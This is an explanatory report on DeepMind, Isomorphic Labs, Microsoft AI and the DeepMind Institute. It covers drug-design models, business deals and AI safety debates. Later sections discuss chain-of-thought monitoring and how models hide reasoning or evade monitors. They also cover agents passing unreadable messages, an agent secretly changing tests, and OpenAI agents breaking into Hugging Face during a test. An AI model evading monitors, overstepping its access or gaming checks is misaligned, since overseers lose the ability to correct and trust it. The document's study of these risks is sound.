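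### Gemini 4

Google had released Gemini 4 by late October. That month, Artificial Analysis titled its assessment of one version of the model "Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1". But in November the firm ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first on its general index of AI models and an OpenAI model second.

Google evidently stayed in the competition, although some commentators had predicted in August that it was leaving. The result is weaker evidence that the reshuffle worked, because Google said before the announcement that it had begun training Gemini 4, and Hassabis praised the model's progress in his farewell memo. Kavukcuoglu deserves much of the credit for the model, but he was already overseeing Gemini when the work started. The next generation of models will be a better test of what he can do with the final say.

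### Hassabis's work since August

Hassabis told staff at the 6 August meeting that he would work on long-term questions, and gave a talk about how AI could advance science and change society. Since then he has brought forward his AGI forecast and taken part in the public debate about governing the technology. Neither memo mentions a budget, staff or research programme for Alphabet's chief scientist. If he has none of these, he needs other executives to act on his ideas.

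Isomorphic Labs is different because he can give orders there. In August he told staff that it was time for AI to prove its "unequivocal value to the world", and that the best way was to help cure diseases such as cancer. Three months later the company raised $5 billion, the largest concrete result of any organisation he has run since the change, although investors were already interested in the spring.

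### How Isomorphic Labs extends AlphaFold

Many drugs work by attaching to a pocket on the surface of a protein and changing what the protein does. Chemists who want to design one on a computer have to solve several problems:

- **The protein's shape.** AlphaFold 2 predicts this from the sequence of amino acids.
- **Where a drug could attach.** Some pockets are hidden and open only when a molecule is in place. Isomorphic's system looks for pockets using the amino acid sequence alone.
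- **How a particular molecule would sit there.** AlphaFold 3, which Isomorphic and Google DeepMind released in 2024, predicts how proteins fit together with small molecules, DNA and RNA.
- **How tightly the molecule would hold on.** Isomorphic's system estimates this as well.

The company calls the system the Isomorphic Labs Drug Design Engine, or IsoDDE. Its estimate of tightness matters because a molecule can fit a pocket well and still come loose too easily to be useful. Chemists describe this with the dissociation constant, K, which is the concentration of the drug at which it occupies half of the target proteins. At a concentration C, in the simplest case, the occupied share is:

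C / (C + K)

If C is 10 units and K is also 10, the drug occupies half of its targets. If chemists improve the molecule until K is 1, the same dose occupies 10/11, or about 91 per cent. A drug that binds more tightly can therefore work at a lower dose, which usually means fewer side effects. Older methods estimate K by simulating the physics of the atoms, which is slow and expensive. In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs reported that IsoDDE was more accurate than the best of these methods and took a fraction of the time.

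IsoDDE also does better with unfamiliar molecules. AlphaFold 3 was often less accurate on proteins and drugs unlike those in its training data, and these unfamiliar cases are the most likely to lead to new medicines. On the Runs N' Poses benchmark, which sorts problems by how much they resemble known structures, IsoDDE was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 in the least familiar group. In a separate test on 334 pairs of antibodies and their targets, it produced very accurate predictions 2.3 times as often as AlphaFold 3. Antibodies are proteins that the immune system uses to recognise invaders, and many modern drugs are versions of them.

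These are large improvements at the beginning of drug development. But a molecule that binds tightly to a protein may still not reach the right organ, or may harm other organs, and changing the protein may not help the patient. Isomorphic plans to spend part of its new funding on modeling how diseases work and preparing for clinical trials, so it evidently doesn't expect better chemistry to be enough.

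Hassabis gave away AlphaFold 2's predictions, but IsoDDE is private. Patients will benefit from it only if Isomorphic or one of its partners brings a drug to market.

### Money, partners and the wait for human trials

Isomorphic has raised $7.7 billion in three rounds, according to *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026). Thrive Capital, an American investment firm, led a $600 million round in spring 2025 and a $2.1 billion round in May 2026. The British government's Sovereign AI Fund was among the new investors in May (Isomorphic Labs, 2026). Greenoaks and Sequoia Capital led the $5 billion round in November, and Alphabet invested again. Jensen (2026) reported in *AI drugmaker Isomorphic restocks with $5B fundraise* that the two 2026 rounds were the largest in biotech that year. The company hasn't disclosed its valuation.

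Isomorphic earns money by working on other companies' drugs. Novartis and Eli Lilly signed research agreements with it in 2024, and Johnson & Johnson is also a partner. It also designs its own drugs, which it plans to test in early trials and then license to larger companies, according to Fortune (2025). In May 2026 R&D World counted 17 active programmes, covering cancer, the immune system and heart disease.

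None of Isomorphic's own drugs had reached human trials when it announced its latest funding on 17 November 2026. Isomorphic Labs (2026) reported good preclinical (laboratory and animal) results, and Hassabis spoke of driving the first programmes "towards clinical trials". The AlphaFold-assisted drugs already in trials came from other companies.

Hassabis originally gave the end of 2025 as the date for the first trials, then changed it to the end of 2026 in January 2026. He later told Bloomberg that he "misspoke" and had meant preclinical work, which had begun by then, according to Quartz (2026). The November announcement left the company about six weeks to meet the new date.

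A delay of a few months would matter little if the drugs worked. Trials in people are a bigger obstacle. They commonly take six years or more, because doctors have to wait to see whether patients improve or develop side effects. Better predictions can reduce failures but can't make a two-year study finish in a month. Hassabis expects AGI by the end of 2029, but if Isomorphic's first drug enters trials around the start of 2027 and takes the usual time, it will reach patients in about 2033.

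## Suleyman: applied AI, Microsoft and humanist superintelligence

Isomorphic Labs may not get a drug to patients until the 2030s. Suleyman wanted DeepMind's technology in hospitals much sooner, and he didn't think hospitals had to wait for AGI. In February 2016 he launched DeepMind Health. Its best-known product was Streams, a phone app for doctors and nurses at the Royal Free, a National Health Service (NHS) hospital trust in north London.

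### Streams and 1.6 million patient records

Streams warned staff about acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function that is easy to miss. It often causes no obvious symptoms, but the blood level of creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove, goes up. The app applied a formula that the NHS already used:

ratio = latest creatinine level / patient's usual level

Streams sent an alert when a patient's latest result was at least 1.5 times their usual level. If the level rose from 80 units to 130, about 1.6 times the usual level, a specialist's phone would show the result with the patient's history. The advantage of Streams, which used no machine learning, was that it warned the right person within minutes.

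The Royal Free gave DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients for this project. Hal Hodson revealed the scale of the transfer in *New Scientist* in April 2016. The records included HIV diagnoses, drug overdoses and abortions, and most of the patients had never had a kidney injury.

In July 2017 the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, found that the Royal Free had broken the Data Protection Act. British hospitals can normally share a patient's records without asking the patient if the purpose is to treat them. But the Royal Free had shared these records to test whether the app was safe, before doctors were using it, and had not properly told the patients. The regulator also saw no good reason for sharing so many records.

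The finding was against the trust, which was legally responsible for the data, not against DeepMind. The trust paid no fine and could keep using Streams, but it had to find a proper legal basis for the work and commission an independent audit. Suleyman and his colleague Dominic King, a surgeon, admitted that in their hurry they had "underestimated the complexity of the NHS" and its rules on patient data. They had designed the app for doctors and nurses and hardly consulted patients.

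Researchers who evaluated Streams at the Royal Free reported in 2019 that staff recognised 96.7 per cent of emergency kidney cases, up from 87.6 per cent, but they found no significant improvement in how many patients recovered.

DeepMind's health researchers did use machine learning elsewhere. In 2019 they reported a system, trained on the records of American military veterans, that predicted 56 per cent of kidney injuries in hospital up to two days ahead, with two false alarms for every correct one. By then Google was absorbing the health team, and it retired Streams in 2021. Suleyman had been right that hospitals could benefit from better software immediately, but Streams also showed how much trouble a lab could cause by moving faster than the rules on consent allowed.

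### Leaving DeepMind, then Google

Suleyman took part in the talks about separating DeepMind from Google but left well before they ended. He went on leave in August 2019, and DeepMind gave no detailed reason. In January 2021 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had removed most of his management duties in 2019 after staff complained that he bullied them. DeepMind had hired an outside lawyer to investigate. DeepMind and Google said that he had since taken training and was not managing large teams.

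In response, Suleyman said he accepted the feedback that he "drove people too hard", and he apologised to those affected. A year later he told Reid Hoffman on a podcast that he had "really screwed up".

At Google, he was a vice president but had no lab of his own. He worked on AI policy and on Google's chatbot LaMDA, and later said that the company's refusal to release it had frustrated him. He left in January 2022, ten months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

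### Inflection and the deal with Microsoft

Inflection AI, which Suleyman started with Hoffman and Karén Simonyan, released its chatbot Pi in May 2023. The name stood for "personal intelligence". Suleyman's team trained Pi to be a kind, patient listener that asked questions and remembered earlier conversations, while competitors focused on answering questions and writing code. Microsoft, Nvidia and other investors invested $1.3 billion in Inflection that June, at a valuation of $4 billion.

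By March 2024 Pi had about a million daily users, but Inflection had no good way to make money from them, and every new model cost more to train. That month Microsoft hired Suleyman, Simonyan and most of Inflection's roughly 70 employees. It reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million, nearly all of it for a licence to its models, but did not buy the company. Inflection used the money to repay its investors with a modest profit. The rest of Inflection turned to selling AI to businesses.

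Britain's competition regulator decided that hiring a team in this way could count as a merger, but it cleared the deal in September 2024 because Inflection had been only a minor competitor.

Inflection was a public benefit corporation, a type of American company whose directors must weigh a social purpose against profit. DeepMind's founders had spent years asking Google for a legal structure with a similar aim. Inflection remained a public benefit corporation, but almost everyone there who could build a frontier model left for Microsoft.

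### What the OpenAI contract prevented

Microsoft made Suleyman head of its consumer AI products, but its contract with OpenAI limited what he could build. Microsoft had been OpenAI's main backer since 2019, and Goldman and Kahn (2025) explain in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’* that the contract barred it from pursuing AGI on its own. The contract also capped the computing power Microsoft could put into any one model, which Suleyman told them was "a big limitation" for such a large company.

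Engineers measure training compute as the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. A common estimate for language models is:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters the model uses for each piece of text, and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) it learns from. The companies never published the cap, but if it was 10^25 operations, Microsoft could have trained a model with 100 billion parameters on about 17 trillion tokens. If it doubled the number of parameters, it would have had to halve the number of tokens. Models improve as developers increase both, so a fixed cap would have left Microsoft further behind each year.

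The division released its first large general model, MAI-1-preview, in August 2025, while the old terms still applied. It ranked 13th for text on Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one.

Microsoft and OpenAI revised the contract on 28 October 2025, when OpenAI was turning its business into a more conventional company. The main changes for Suleyman were:

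- Microsoft could pursue AGI alone or with other partners.
- A compute cap remained only for AGI work that used OpenAI's intellectual property, and it was well above the size of the leading models of the time.
- Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including any that came after AGI.
- An independent panel of experts would have to confirm any announcement by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Until then OpenAI's board could decide by itself and cut Microsoft off from later technology.

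The panel arrangement evidently didn't last, since OpenAI's president said in September 2026 that AGI no longer had any contractual consequences. But Microsoft remained free to build its own frontier models, and Suleyman described the result to Goldman and Kahn as a "best-of-both environment".

### The superintelligence team and a narrower job

Nine days after the revision, Suleyman announced the MAI Superintelligence Team. Simonyan became its chief scientist, and other senior people in the division also joined the team, according to Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025). Suleyman also hired researchers from Google, DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. He said Microsoft would need several years to become fully self-sufficient in AI.

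According to *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025), Suleyman was still responsible for several consumer products, including the Copilot chatbot, the Bing search engine and the Edge browser. In March 2026 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, combined the consumer and business versions of Copilot under another executive, Jacob Andreou, who reported directly to Nadella. Suleyman kept responsibility for the models and the superintelligence team.

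On paper this was a demotion, since most people used Microsoft's AI through Copilot, and it had never come close to ChatGPT's popularity. It also left Suleyman in charge of the work that the OpenAI contract had previously restricted. Hassabis's job changed in the opposite direction five months later, when he gave up control of Google's models.

### The seven models of June 2026

Microsoft announced seven models of its own on 2 June 2026, although one, MAI-Voice-2-Flash, was not yet available. The table combines the cheaper, faster Flash versions with their main models.

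| Model | What it does | Result at launch | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-Thinking-1 | Reasoning, writing and coding | 52.8 per cent on SWE-Bench Pro; 97 per cent on AIME 2025 | Microsoft |
| MAI-Code-1-Flash | Coding | 51 per cent on SWE-Bench Pro | Microsoft |
| MAI-Image-2.5 and its Flash version | Making and editing images | Second place for image editing | Voters on Arena |
| MAI-Transcribe-1.5 | Turning speech into text | Lowest average error across 43 languages | Microsoft, on a public test |
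| MAI-Voice-2 and its Flash version | Turning text into speech | No ranking announced | – |

SWE-Bench Pro tests difficult repairs and additions to real software, and AIME is an American mathematics competition for school students. MAI-Thinking-1's coding score was level with that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1* (2026). In a blind comparison on 1,276 tasks, professional raters also preferred its answers to those of Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller Anthropic model.

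This was a respectable result for a division that had been free to train large models for only seven months. MAI-Thinking-1 has about a trillion parameters but uses only 35 billion of them per token, which makes it fairly cheap to run. Microsoft also trained it without distillation, the practice of teaching a model to imitate a stronger one's answers. But Opus 4.6 was four months old by then, and Microsoft took its competitors' scores from their own publications instead of testing every model under the same conditions.

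The image result is more independent but quite close. Microsoft AI's *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026) gives MAI-Image-2.5 an Arena score of 1,403, against 1,389 for Google's Nano Banana 2. On the scale Arena uses, the expected share of votes for the stronger model is:

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here d is the difference between the scores. A difference of 14 points means voters would prefer Microsoft's picture to Google's 52 per cent of the time. Suleyman called the transcription model the best in the world. It had the best average, but other systems did better in 25 of the 43 languages.

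Microsoft's main commercial idea was to let customers train these models further on their own work, a process it calls Frontier Tuning. The customer sets up a simulated version of a task, such as preparing a spreadsheet, and the model practises it through reinforcement learning. The customer keeps the resulting model. Suleyman wrote in *Building a hill-climbing machine* (2026) that a version tuned for Excel matched OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and was up to ten times more efficient. The efficiency figure is a projection from prices and estimated running costs.

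Suleyman also returned to medicine. Microsoft agreed to build a healthcare model with the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, using the clinic's records with patients' identities removed. The clinic will own the model and use it in its hospitals first. The Royal Free, by contrast, had given DeepMind identifiable records before patients knew about it.

By September Microsoft had newer versions of its coding, image and transcription models, but Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (2026) page still listed MAI-Thinking-1 as the company's reasoning model. On 7 December Suleyman told a Fortune conference that Microsoft was two or perhaps three months behind the frontier. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *No, you can’t make Claude or ChatGPT ‘suffer’* that Suleyman said the lag was deliberate because being at the very front costs so much.

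MAI-Thinking-1 doesn't support a gap that small. In June it only matched a model from February, and other labs released much stronger ones in the autumn. Suleyman may have been thinking of a model Microsoft hadn't released. "Deliberately" is also hard to reconcile with what he told Goldman and Kahn a year earlier, that he wanted his team to focus on "the absolute frontier". The old contract probably delayed Microsoft more than any decision to hold back did.

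### What humanist superintelligence means

Suleyman defines humanist superintelligence as "advanced AI designed to remain controllable, aligned, and firmly in service to humanity" in the announcement *MAI’s Superintelligence Team is built to pursue a bold new vision* (2025). "Aligned" means the system's aims fit with what people want. His longer essay, *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), gives more detail.

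Such a system may be far better than any person at a particular kind of work. Suleyman's examples are diagnosing illness, finding materials for better batteries and helping to make fusion power practical. It may also be a personal companion that teaches, organises and gets things done for its user. But it should tend to specialise in one field, have restricted autonomy and always stay under human direction. In his Project Syndicate article *Toward Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), Suleyman also rejects a system that can "endlessly improve and run away with itself".

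The goal of AGI is breadth, while humanist superintelligence starts from a problem and aims for as much ability as the problem needs. Suleyman could therefore count a medical system as a success even if it couldn't run a shop or write a symphony. Legg would not consider that system even minimal AGI. Suleyman argues that several specialised systems would be easier to contain than one that could do everything.

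His best example shows a problem with this argument. MAI-DxO, a Microsoft research system, works through hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* by asking questions and ordering tests to reach a diagnosis. It got 85 per cent right, while experienced doctors got about 20 per cent. The doctors had to work without colleagues, books or search engines, so the comparison favours the machine, but the gap is still very large. MAI-DxO got its best score using o3, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. It is specialised only because the software around o3 restricts the model to medical questions. o3 itself can still do many other things, so anyone who wants to contain MAI-DxO has to contain o3 too.

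The definition has also become looser. In November 2025 Suleyman wrote of systems that serve "people and humanity more generally". By June 2026 this had become "people and organizations", and he had dropped the preference for specialised systems from the definition. The promises of human control and of not replacing people remained, although the second is in tension with his forecast that AI will soon automate most white-collar computer work.

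### Where control costs capability

Suleyman acknowledged to Albergotti that these limits would require developers to give up some capability to keep people in control. He said humans had never had to make this trade-off before. One of his examples was the language AI systems use with each other.

A language model turns words into long lists of numbers and does its calculations on those. Two AI agents working together can write to each other in English, or engineers can let them exchange the lists directly. One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits of information. A list of 4,000 numbers at 16 bits each has room for 64,000 bits, more than 3,000 times as much. The agents would not use all of that room, but they could share half-formed ideas and fine distinctions that take many sentences to write out. But no supervisor could read their messages. Suleyman would require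 readable language and accept slower, less capable agents.

Microsoft put this rule and others into a draft code of conduct for its MAI models on 14 September 2026. The models must communicate in ways people can understand and never resist correction or shutdown, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026), a Reuters report. Hennis (2026), in *Microsoft’s AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*, picks out several more specific rules:

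- A model working alone must have an agreed stopping point and can't continue past it without new permission.
- It must not hide what it has done from human auditors.
- It should have no more access to computer systems than the task needs.
- It must not treat text in a file, a website or a message from another AI as an instruction with authority.
- It must fail at its task if succeeding would mean seriously breaking the code.

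The last rule would have mattered in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An MAI agent in the same position would have to stay inside the test and accept a lower score. An agent repairing a customer's payroll system must likewise stop when it reaches its stopping point, even if it knows how to fix the fault and employees will be paid late.

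So far, though, Microsoft has mostly just promised to accept this trade-off. In September it was not using the draft code to train its models, and it planned a revised version for the end of the year to guide development from 2027. Microsoft describes the code as a "north star", not a guarantee of how its current models behave. The code doesn't cover other companies' models, so it doesn't apply to a Copilot feature that runs on an OpenAI model.

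Competition makes the promise harder to keep. Suleyman admits in his essay that less safe systems might develop faster, and that no company can solve this alone. Herrera (2026) reports in *Microsoft AI chief* that in September Suleyman called on the leading labs to show outside experts how capable their models are.

### Is it a slogan for business software?

Goldman and Kahn called superintelligence "better marketing than science" when Microsoft announced the team. Albergotti thought Suleyman's worries about safety were sincere, but pointed out that Microsoft's business customers want much the same kind of AI for commercial reasons, and would be happy with average intelligence if it were extremely reliable. An AI that stays within its instructions and can explain what it did is easier to sell to a bank, whether or not it makes humanity safer.

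The June models fit this description well. Microsoft advertised their low cost and carefully licensed training data, and trained them for Excel and for GitHub Copilot, its assistant for programmers. Microsoft AI's *Hill-climbing MAI models for GitHub Copilot and Excel* describes plans to do the same for Outlook, PowerPoint and other office products, and none of this work requires superintelligence.

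Suleyman answers that Microsoft will accept real limits. "We cannot just accelerate at all costs," he told Albergotti, describing the alternative as a "crazy suicide mission". He told Goldman and Kahn that companies should go as fast as possible without harming people. He had warned about uncontrollable AI long before he had Microsoft products to sell. A post on the forum LessWrong, also called *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, anticipates the charge of "safety washing" but treats his essay as an honest attempt to think about the future.

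Useful business software and controllable AI overlap, so products that are both can't settle the argument. Only cases where safety loses Microsoft money count. One small case supports Suleyman. In October 2025, days after OpenAI said it would allow erotic conversations for adults, he ruled out offering them at Microsoft. It would be stronger evidence if Microsoft held back a valuable office agent because people couldn't supervise it well enough.

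MAI-Thinking-1's training shows how the two aims can conflict. Microsoft penalized unsafe answers and unnecessary refusals in the same scoring system, giving more weight to mistakes that could do more harm. Penalizing refusals is sensible, because a model that refuses everything is useless. But Microsoft sets the weights, and its customers complain much more often about refusals than about rare dangers.

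### The argument against AI that seems conscious

The most disputed limit Suleyman proposes for AI is on how it presents itself. In August 2025 he published the essay *We must build AI for people; not to be a person*, about what he calls seemingly conscious AI, which people could believe was conscious even if it was not. He thought developers could build it within two or three years by combining abilities that already existed or soon would: fluent and sympathetic conversation, a long memory, a consistent personality, goals of its own, and claims to have feelings.

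The programmer Willison quotes a passage on his blog in which Suleyman feared that many of those people would then campaign for AI rights and even citizenship. Suleyman also feared a new and bitter dispute about who deserves protection, and thought lonely or unwell users might lose touch with reality. He therefore wants developers to remove the signs of consciousness, so that an AI always presents itself as an AI and never claims to suffer or to want a life of its own.

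Anil Seth, a neuroscientist who studies consciousness, agreed that developers should avoid building AI that seems conscious, but disputed Suleyman's description of it as "inevitable". Seth called it "a design choice", according to *Microsoft AI CEO Suleyman is worried about ‘AI psychosis’* (2025). Suleyman has made some of those design choices himself. Pi was a sympathetic companion with a memory, and in October 2025 Microsoft gave Copilot a better memory and an optional animated face called Mico. Suleyman opposes AI that claims to have feelings, and neither product does, but users can still become attached to a friendly voice.

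In September 2026 he directed the argument at Anthropic, which studies "model welfare", the question of whether an AI's own interests might matter. Anthropic trains its model Claude with a document it calls a constitution, which treats Claude's moral status as uncertain. Suleyman called the result "an epistemic hall of mirrors", in which Anthropic teaches Claude to talk as if it might have an inner life and people then take what Claude says as evidence that it does. He also warned that an AI that believed its rights were under attack could become impossible to control (Constantin 2026, *Microsoft AI chief says Anthropic is wrong about Claude*). Microsoft has invested in Anthropic, but it also competes with it and wants to stop paying for its models.

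Anthropic has taken milder practical measures than this suggests. It let two Claude models end conversations with persistently abusive users in rare, extreme cases. Leaving a chat is very different from resisting shutdown, and Claude's constitution gives priority to not undermining human oversight. Suleyman worries about what such habits could lead to in a much more capable system that considers how it feels before following instructions.

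The best counter-argument accepts Suleyman's point about the mirrors and applies it to his proposal. Training that can make an unconscious machine claim to suffer can also make a conscious machine deny it. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Mustafa Suleyman's Seemingly Conscious AI post* objects that Suleyman's rule would hide the evidence. The commenter would treat an AI's sustained, persuasive argument for its own consciousness as a safety emergency, even if the AI felt nothing, because people would need to know that it considered itself conscious. A developer that had trained its models never to raise the subject might not find out.

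Researchers would then have to look inside the models instead of relying on their output. At the December conference the interviewer, Jeremy Kahn, mentioned studies that found patterns inside AI models that work something like pain. Suleyman dismissed them, saying that only a biological pain network makes suffering possible, and described a model as "a matrix multiplication which exists in abstract bit space".

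Many philosophers would disagree, because they think consciousness depends on how a system is organised, not on what it is made of. Someone could describe a brain just as dismissively, as charged particles moving through membranes. Nobody has shown which side is right, so Suleyman's biological requirement is an assumption. It also conflicts with what he said a month earlier. According to Landymore (2026) in *Microsoft AI CEO Says He's Open to Agents Deserving Rights*, he was willing to consider rights for AI if he saw evidence that it was conscious, but no test of a computer program could produce that evidence if only living tissue can suffer.

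## Legg, the DeepMind Institute and the dispute over pace

Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman (2015), all still at DeepMind at the time, called safety a topic "we should all be thinking about very seriously" in *General Purpose Learning Machines*. By September 2026 the dispute was over whether AI companies should slow down until safety research caught up. Suleyman had responded mainly by setting limits on Microsoft's own models. Legg was working on the question at Google DeepMind, where he studied the risks of AGI and had just become the editor of a new forum on the subject.

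### What a chief AGI scientist does

The title has no standard duties. Legg's AGI Safety Council recommends safety measures to the lab, and he writes papers with the lab's researchers. The fullest account of their approach is *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which Rohin Shah, Legg and more than two dozen colleagues published in April 2025. They considered harm serious enough to affect humanity as a whole and sorted the risks into four kinds:

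- misuse, when a person uses an AI to do harm, for example to attack a power grid
- misalignment, when the AI does something it knows its developers wouldn't want, such as deceiving them
- mistakes, when the AI does harm without realising it, as when a system running a power grid overloads a line because it doesn't know the line needs repair
- structural risks, when harm comes from the way many people, companies and AI systems affect one another, and no single one of them is at fault

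Shah and his colleagues recommend guarding against misuse by testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting the trained network from theft and controlling who can use it. Misalignment is harder to address because people may not be able to tell whether a very capable system's answer is good. One remedy is amplified oversight, in which a second AI looks for flaws in the answer and a person judges only the points in dispute. The lab would also prepare for its training to fail by treating the model like an employee who might be working against the company, limiting its access and having another system watch it.

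For this plan, the researchers assume that a given increase in computing power and research effort won't produce a sudden leap in ability, so a safety method that works on one model will probably work on the next. But they also think AI may speed up AI research. If five generations of models arrive in one year instead of five years, safety researchers will have a fifth of the time to work on each.

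The paper gives much less space to mistakes, which ordinary engineering care can reduce, and to structural risks, such as a race between AI companies or mass unemployment, which no lab can fix alone. Legg has recently turned to such structural problems. In January 2026 the lab advertised for a chief AGI economist in London to study how economies could work after AGI, according to Business Today's *Google DeepMind to study how economies function after AGI* (2026). Legg publicised the job himself, writing that AGI was "on the horizon", according to AI CERTs' *DeepMind AGI Economist Role Signals Post-Scarcity Planning*. He has also suggested, as a rule of thumb, that AI will most change the jobs a person can do entirely from a laptop.

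The subject needs an economist because AI can make workers poorer even as it raises a country's total income. Suppose a country has an income of 100, of which 60 goes to wages. If AI doubles that income to 200 but the share going to wages falls to 25 per cent, total wages fall from 60 to 50, and the gains go to the owners of companies, data centres and land.

### The institute and its first essays

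Google DeepMind launched the DeepMind Institute on 16 September 2026. Its directors are Legg, Hassabis and James Manyika, Google's president of research, labs, technology and society, and Legg is also managing editor. So far the institute is mainly a website that publishes essays, though *Google DeepMind lance Institut DeepMind, un groupe de réflexion* (2026) describes it as a think tank inside the company. The directors set it up because they think society can't agree on how to handle AGI without "broad-based intellectual discussion and debate", as Curi (2026) reports in *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI*. They have not announced a budget or an outside funder, so Google, which employs all three, presumably pays for it.

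In their opening essay the directors describe attacks on computer systems and biological risks as current concerns, according to Constantin. They also mention a possible loss of control over future systems that improve themselves. The home page of the DeepMind Institute lists four more essays:

| Essay | Written by | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| *The case for reasoning transparency* | Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan | Keeping AI's reasoning readable |
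| *Economic policy for AGI* | Julian Jacobs and Alex Imas | Eleven policies for managing economic disruption |
| *Principles for a new utopianism* | Stephen Cave | Which changes people should want from AGI |
| *A framework for frontier AI and the dawning of a new age* | Demis Hassabis | Testing the most capable models |

Cave, a philosopher at Cambridge, treats the turmoil of the twentieth century as a warning and proposes a practical utopianism "of humility and hope". Hassabis wrote the framework essay alone and had published it in July, while he was still chief executive of the lab.

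Jacobs and Imas compare their eleven policies for helping societies cope with increasingly capable AI. No single policy is likely to suit every outcome, because much depends on what happens to wages. Retraining helps a bookkeeper who loses her job only if employers still pay people well for other work. If they don't, she needs another source of income, such as a share of the profits from AI. But a government that commits to a huge programme of payments will waste a lot of money if AGI is decades away.

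### Keeping AI's reasoning readable

Shah and Dragan's essay is about a safety method that relies on reading the notes today's models write while they solve problems. A model can do only a limited amount of thinking in one step, as Hashim (2026) explains in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, so to solve a hard problem it writes down an intermediate result, reads it back and continues from there. Researchers call these notes a chain of thought. If a model that is supposed to repair a program writes that it will secretly change the test instead, a person or another AI reading the notes can stop it.

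Legg and Dragan wrote about this with Korbak, Balesni and many other researchers in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025). The paper argues that the notes are informative because models need them for long problems and tend to think "aloud" even when they don't have to. It also warns that developers could easily lose this advantage, for instance by adopting designs in which models do more of their reasoning internally.

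Shah and Dragan's main technical idea is a limit on "opaque serial depth", the number of calculations a model can do one after another without writing anything readable. In a simplified form it is:

depth = L × r

L is the number of layers in the network, and r is the number of times the model runs through them before it writes the next word. For a problem that needs 100,000 calculations in a row, a model with 100 layers that runs through them once per word has to write at least 1,000 words of notes. If it runs through them 20 times per word, it can write as few as 50, and it may leave out what a supervisor most needs to read.

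Early in September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique of this general kind had improved GPT-6 Astra but made it reveal less of its thinking. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said that, if true, this might be "the single worst development" for AI safety so far. Constantin's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) points out that people on both sides of the argument had helped write the 2025 paper, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Within days, Pachocki's *An Alien Mind* (2026) called for stronger safeguards and international coordination.

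Shah and Dragan are worried by Astra's decline in transparency and think competition may weaken companies' reasons to reverse it, according to 凤凰网科技. They don't ask developers to stop making models more capable, because they think developers can design for transparency from the start. InternetUA's *Google DeepMind запускає інститут*, a Ukrainian account of the essays, describes two options for regulators, capping opaque serial depth or requiring a developer to show that a less readable model is just as easy to monitor.

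Models do not always write honest notes, however. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic put hints about the answers in test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its notes mentioned it only about a quarter of the time. This was a difficult test for the method, though, because a model can use a hint without writing anything down. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind used tasks too hard for a model to do without notes. The models could hide a harmful plan from a monitor only with considerable help. The method therefore works best on complicated plans, which are also the most dangerous. It would work less well on those plans if a model could do far more thinking between words.

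The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends using the notes as one layer of protection among several and publishing tests of how readable they are. Winter (2026) makes a legal argument for readability in *Suspicious Minds*, saying that AI that nobody can monitor undermines accountability. After an accident, for example, investigators would have less evidence of why a system acted as it did. Suleyman agrees with his former colleagues on this, since Microsoft's draft code has a similar rule.

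### How free is an institute inside Google?

The institute publishes its essays with a notice that they are not Google's official view, and the directors expect contributors to disagree with one another. People outside Google can write for the institute, as Cave did. But the sharpest criticism in the first essays is of OpenAI, one of Google's main competitors, so the institute risked little by publishing it.

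An essay about Gemini would be a harder test of the institute's independence. In May 2025 Google began showing outside developers summaries of Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning instead of the raw text. Google's own staff could still read the original, so the change was less serious than if the model had written down less of its reasoning. But it prevented outside researchers from checking Google's claims. The institute would look more independent if it publicly demanded that Google reverse this policy, or criticized Gemini's use on the Pentagon's classified networks.

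Google has a poor record with research that embarrasses it. In 2020 it asked Timnit Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics team, to withdraw a paper about the dangers of large language models or remove the names of its Google authors. Gebru objected and says Google fired her, while Google says it accepted her resignation. More recently, DeepMind delayed some papers by six months for commercial reasons, another sign that Google's interests affect what its researchers can publish and when.

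The institute is probably free to host real disagreement about AGI, but not to seriously damage Google. If Legg wanted to publish something that Google's leaders were determined to stop, no known independent board or separate funding would protect him. The institute also has no say in what Google builds. DeepMind's old Ethics Board had legal power on paper but produced no public work. The institute's essays can still influence governments, and one of the first four contains a detailed proposal for governments.

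### Hassabis's plan for a standards body

Hassabis wants the United States to lead a new body that assesses the most capable AI models. The Decoder compares it to FINRA, the private organisation that writes rules for American stockbrokers and can fine or ban them. Like FINRA, the new body would get money from the industry it oversees.

At first, developers would voluntarily submit models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved useful, passing them could become a condition for offering a frontier model in the United States. The body would design its early tests with AI companies and later develop secret ones, because a company that knows the questions can train its model to pass. If the danger grew, the body could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

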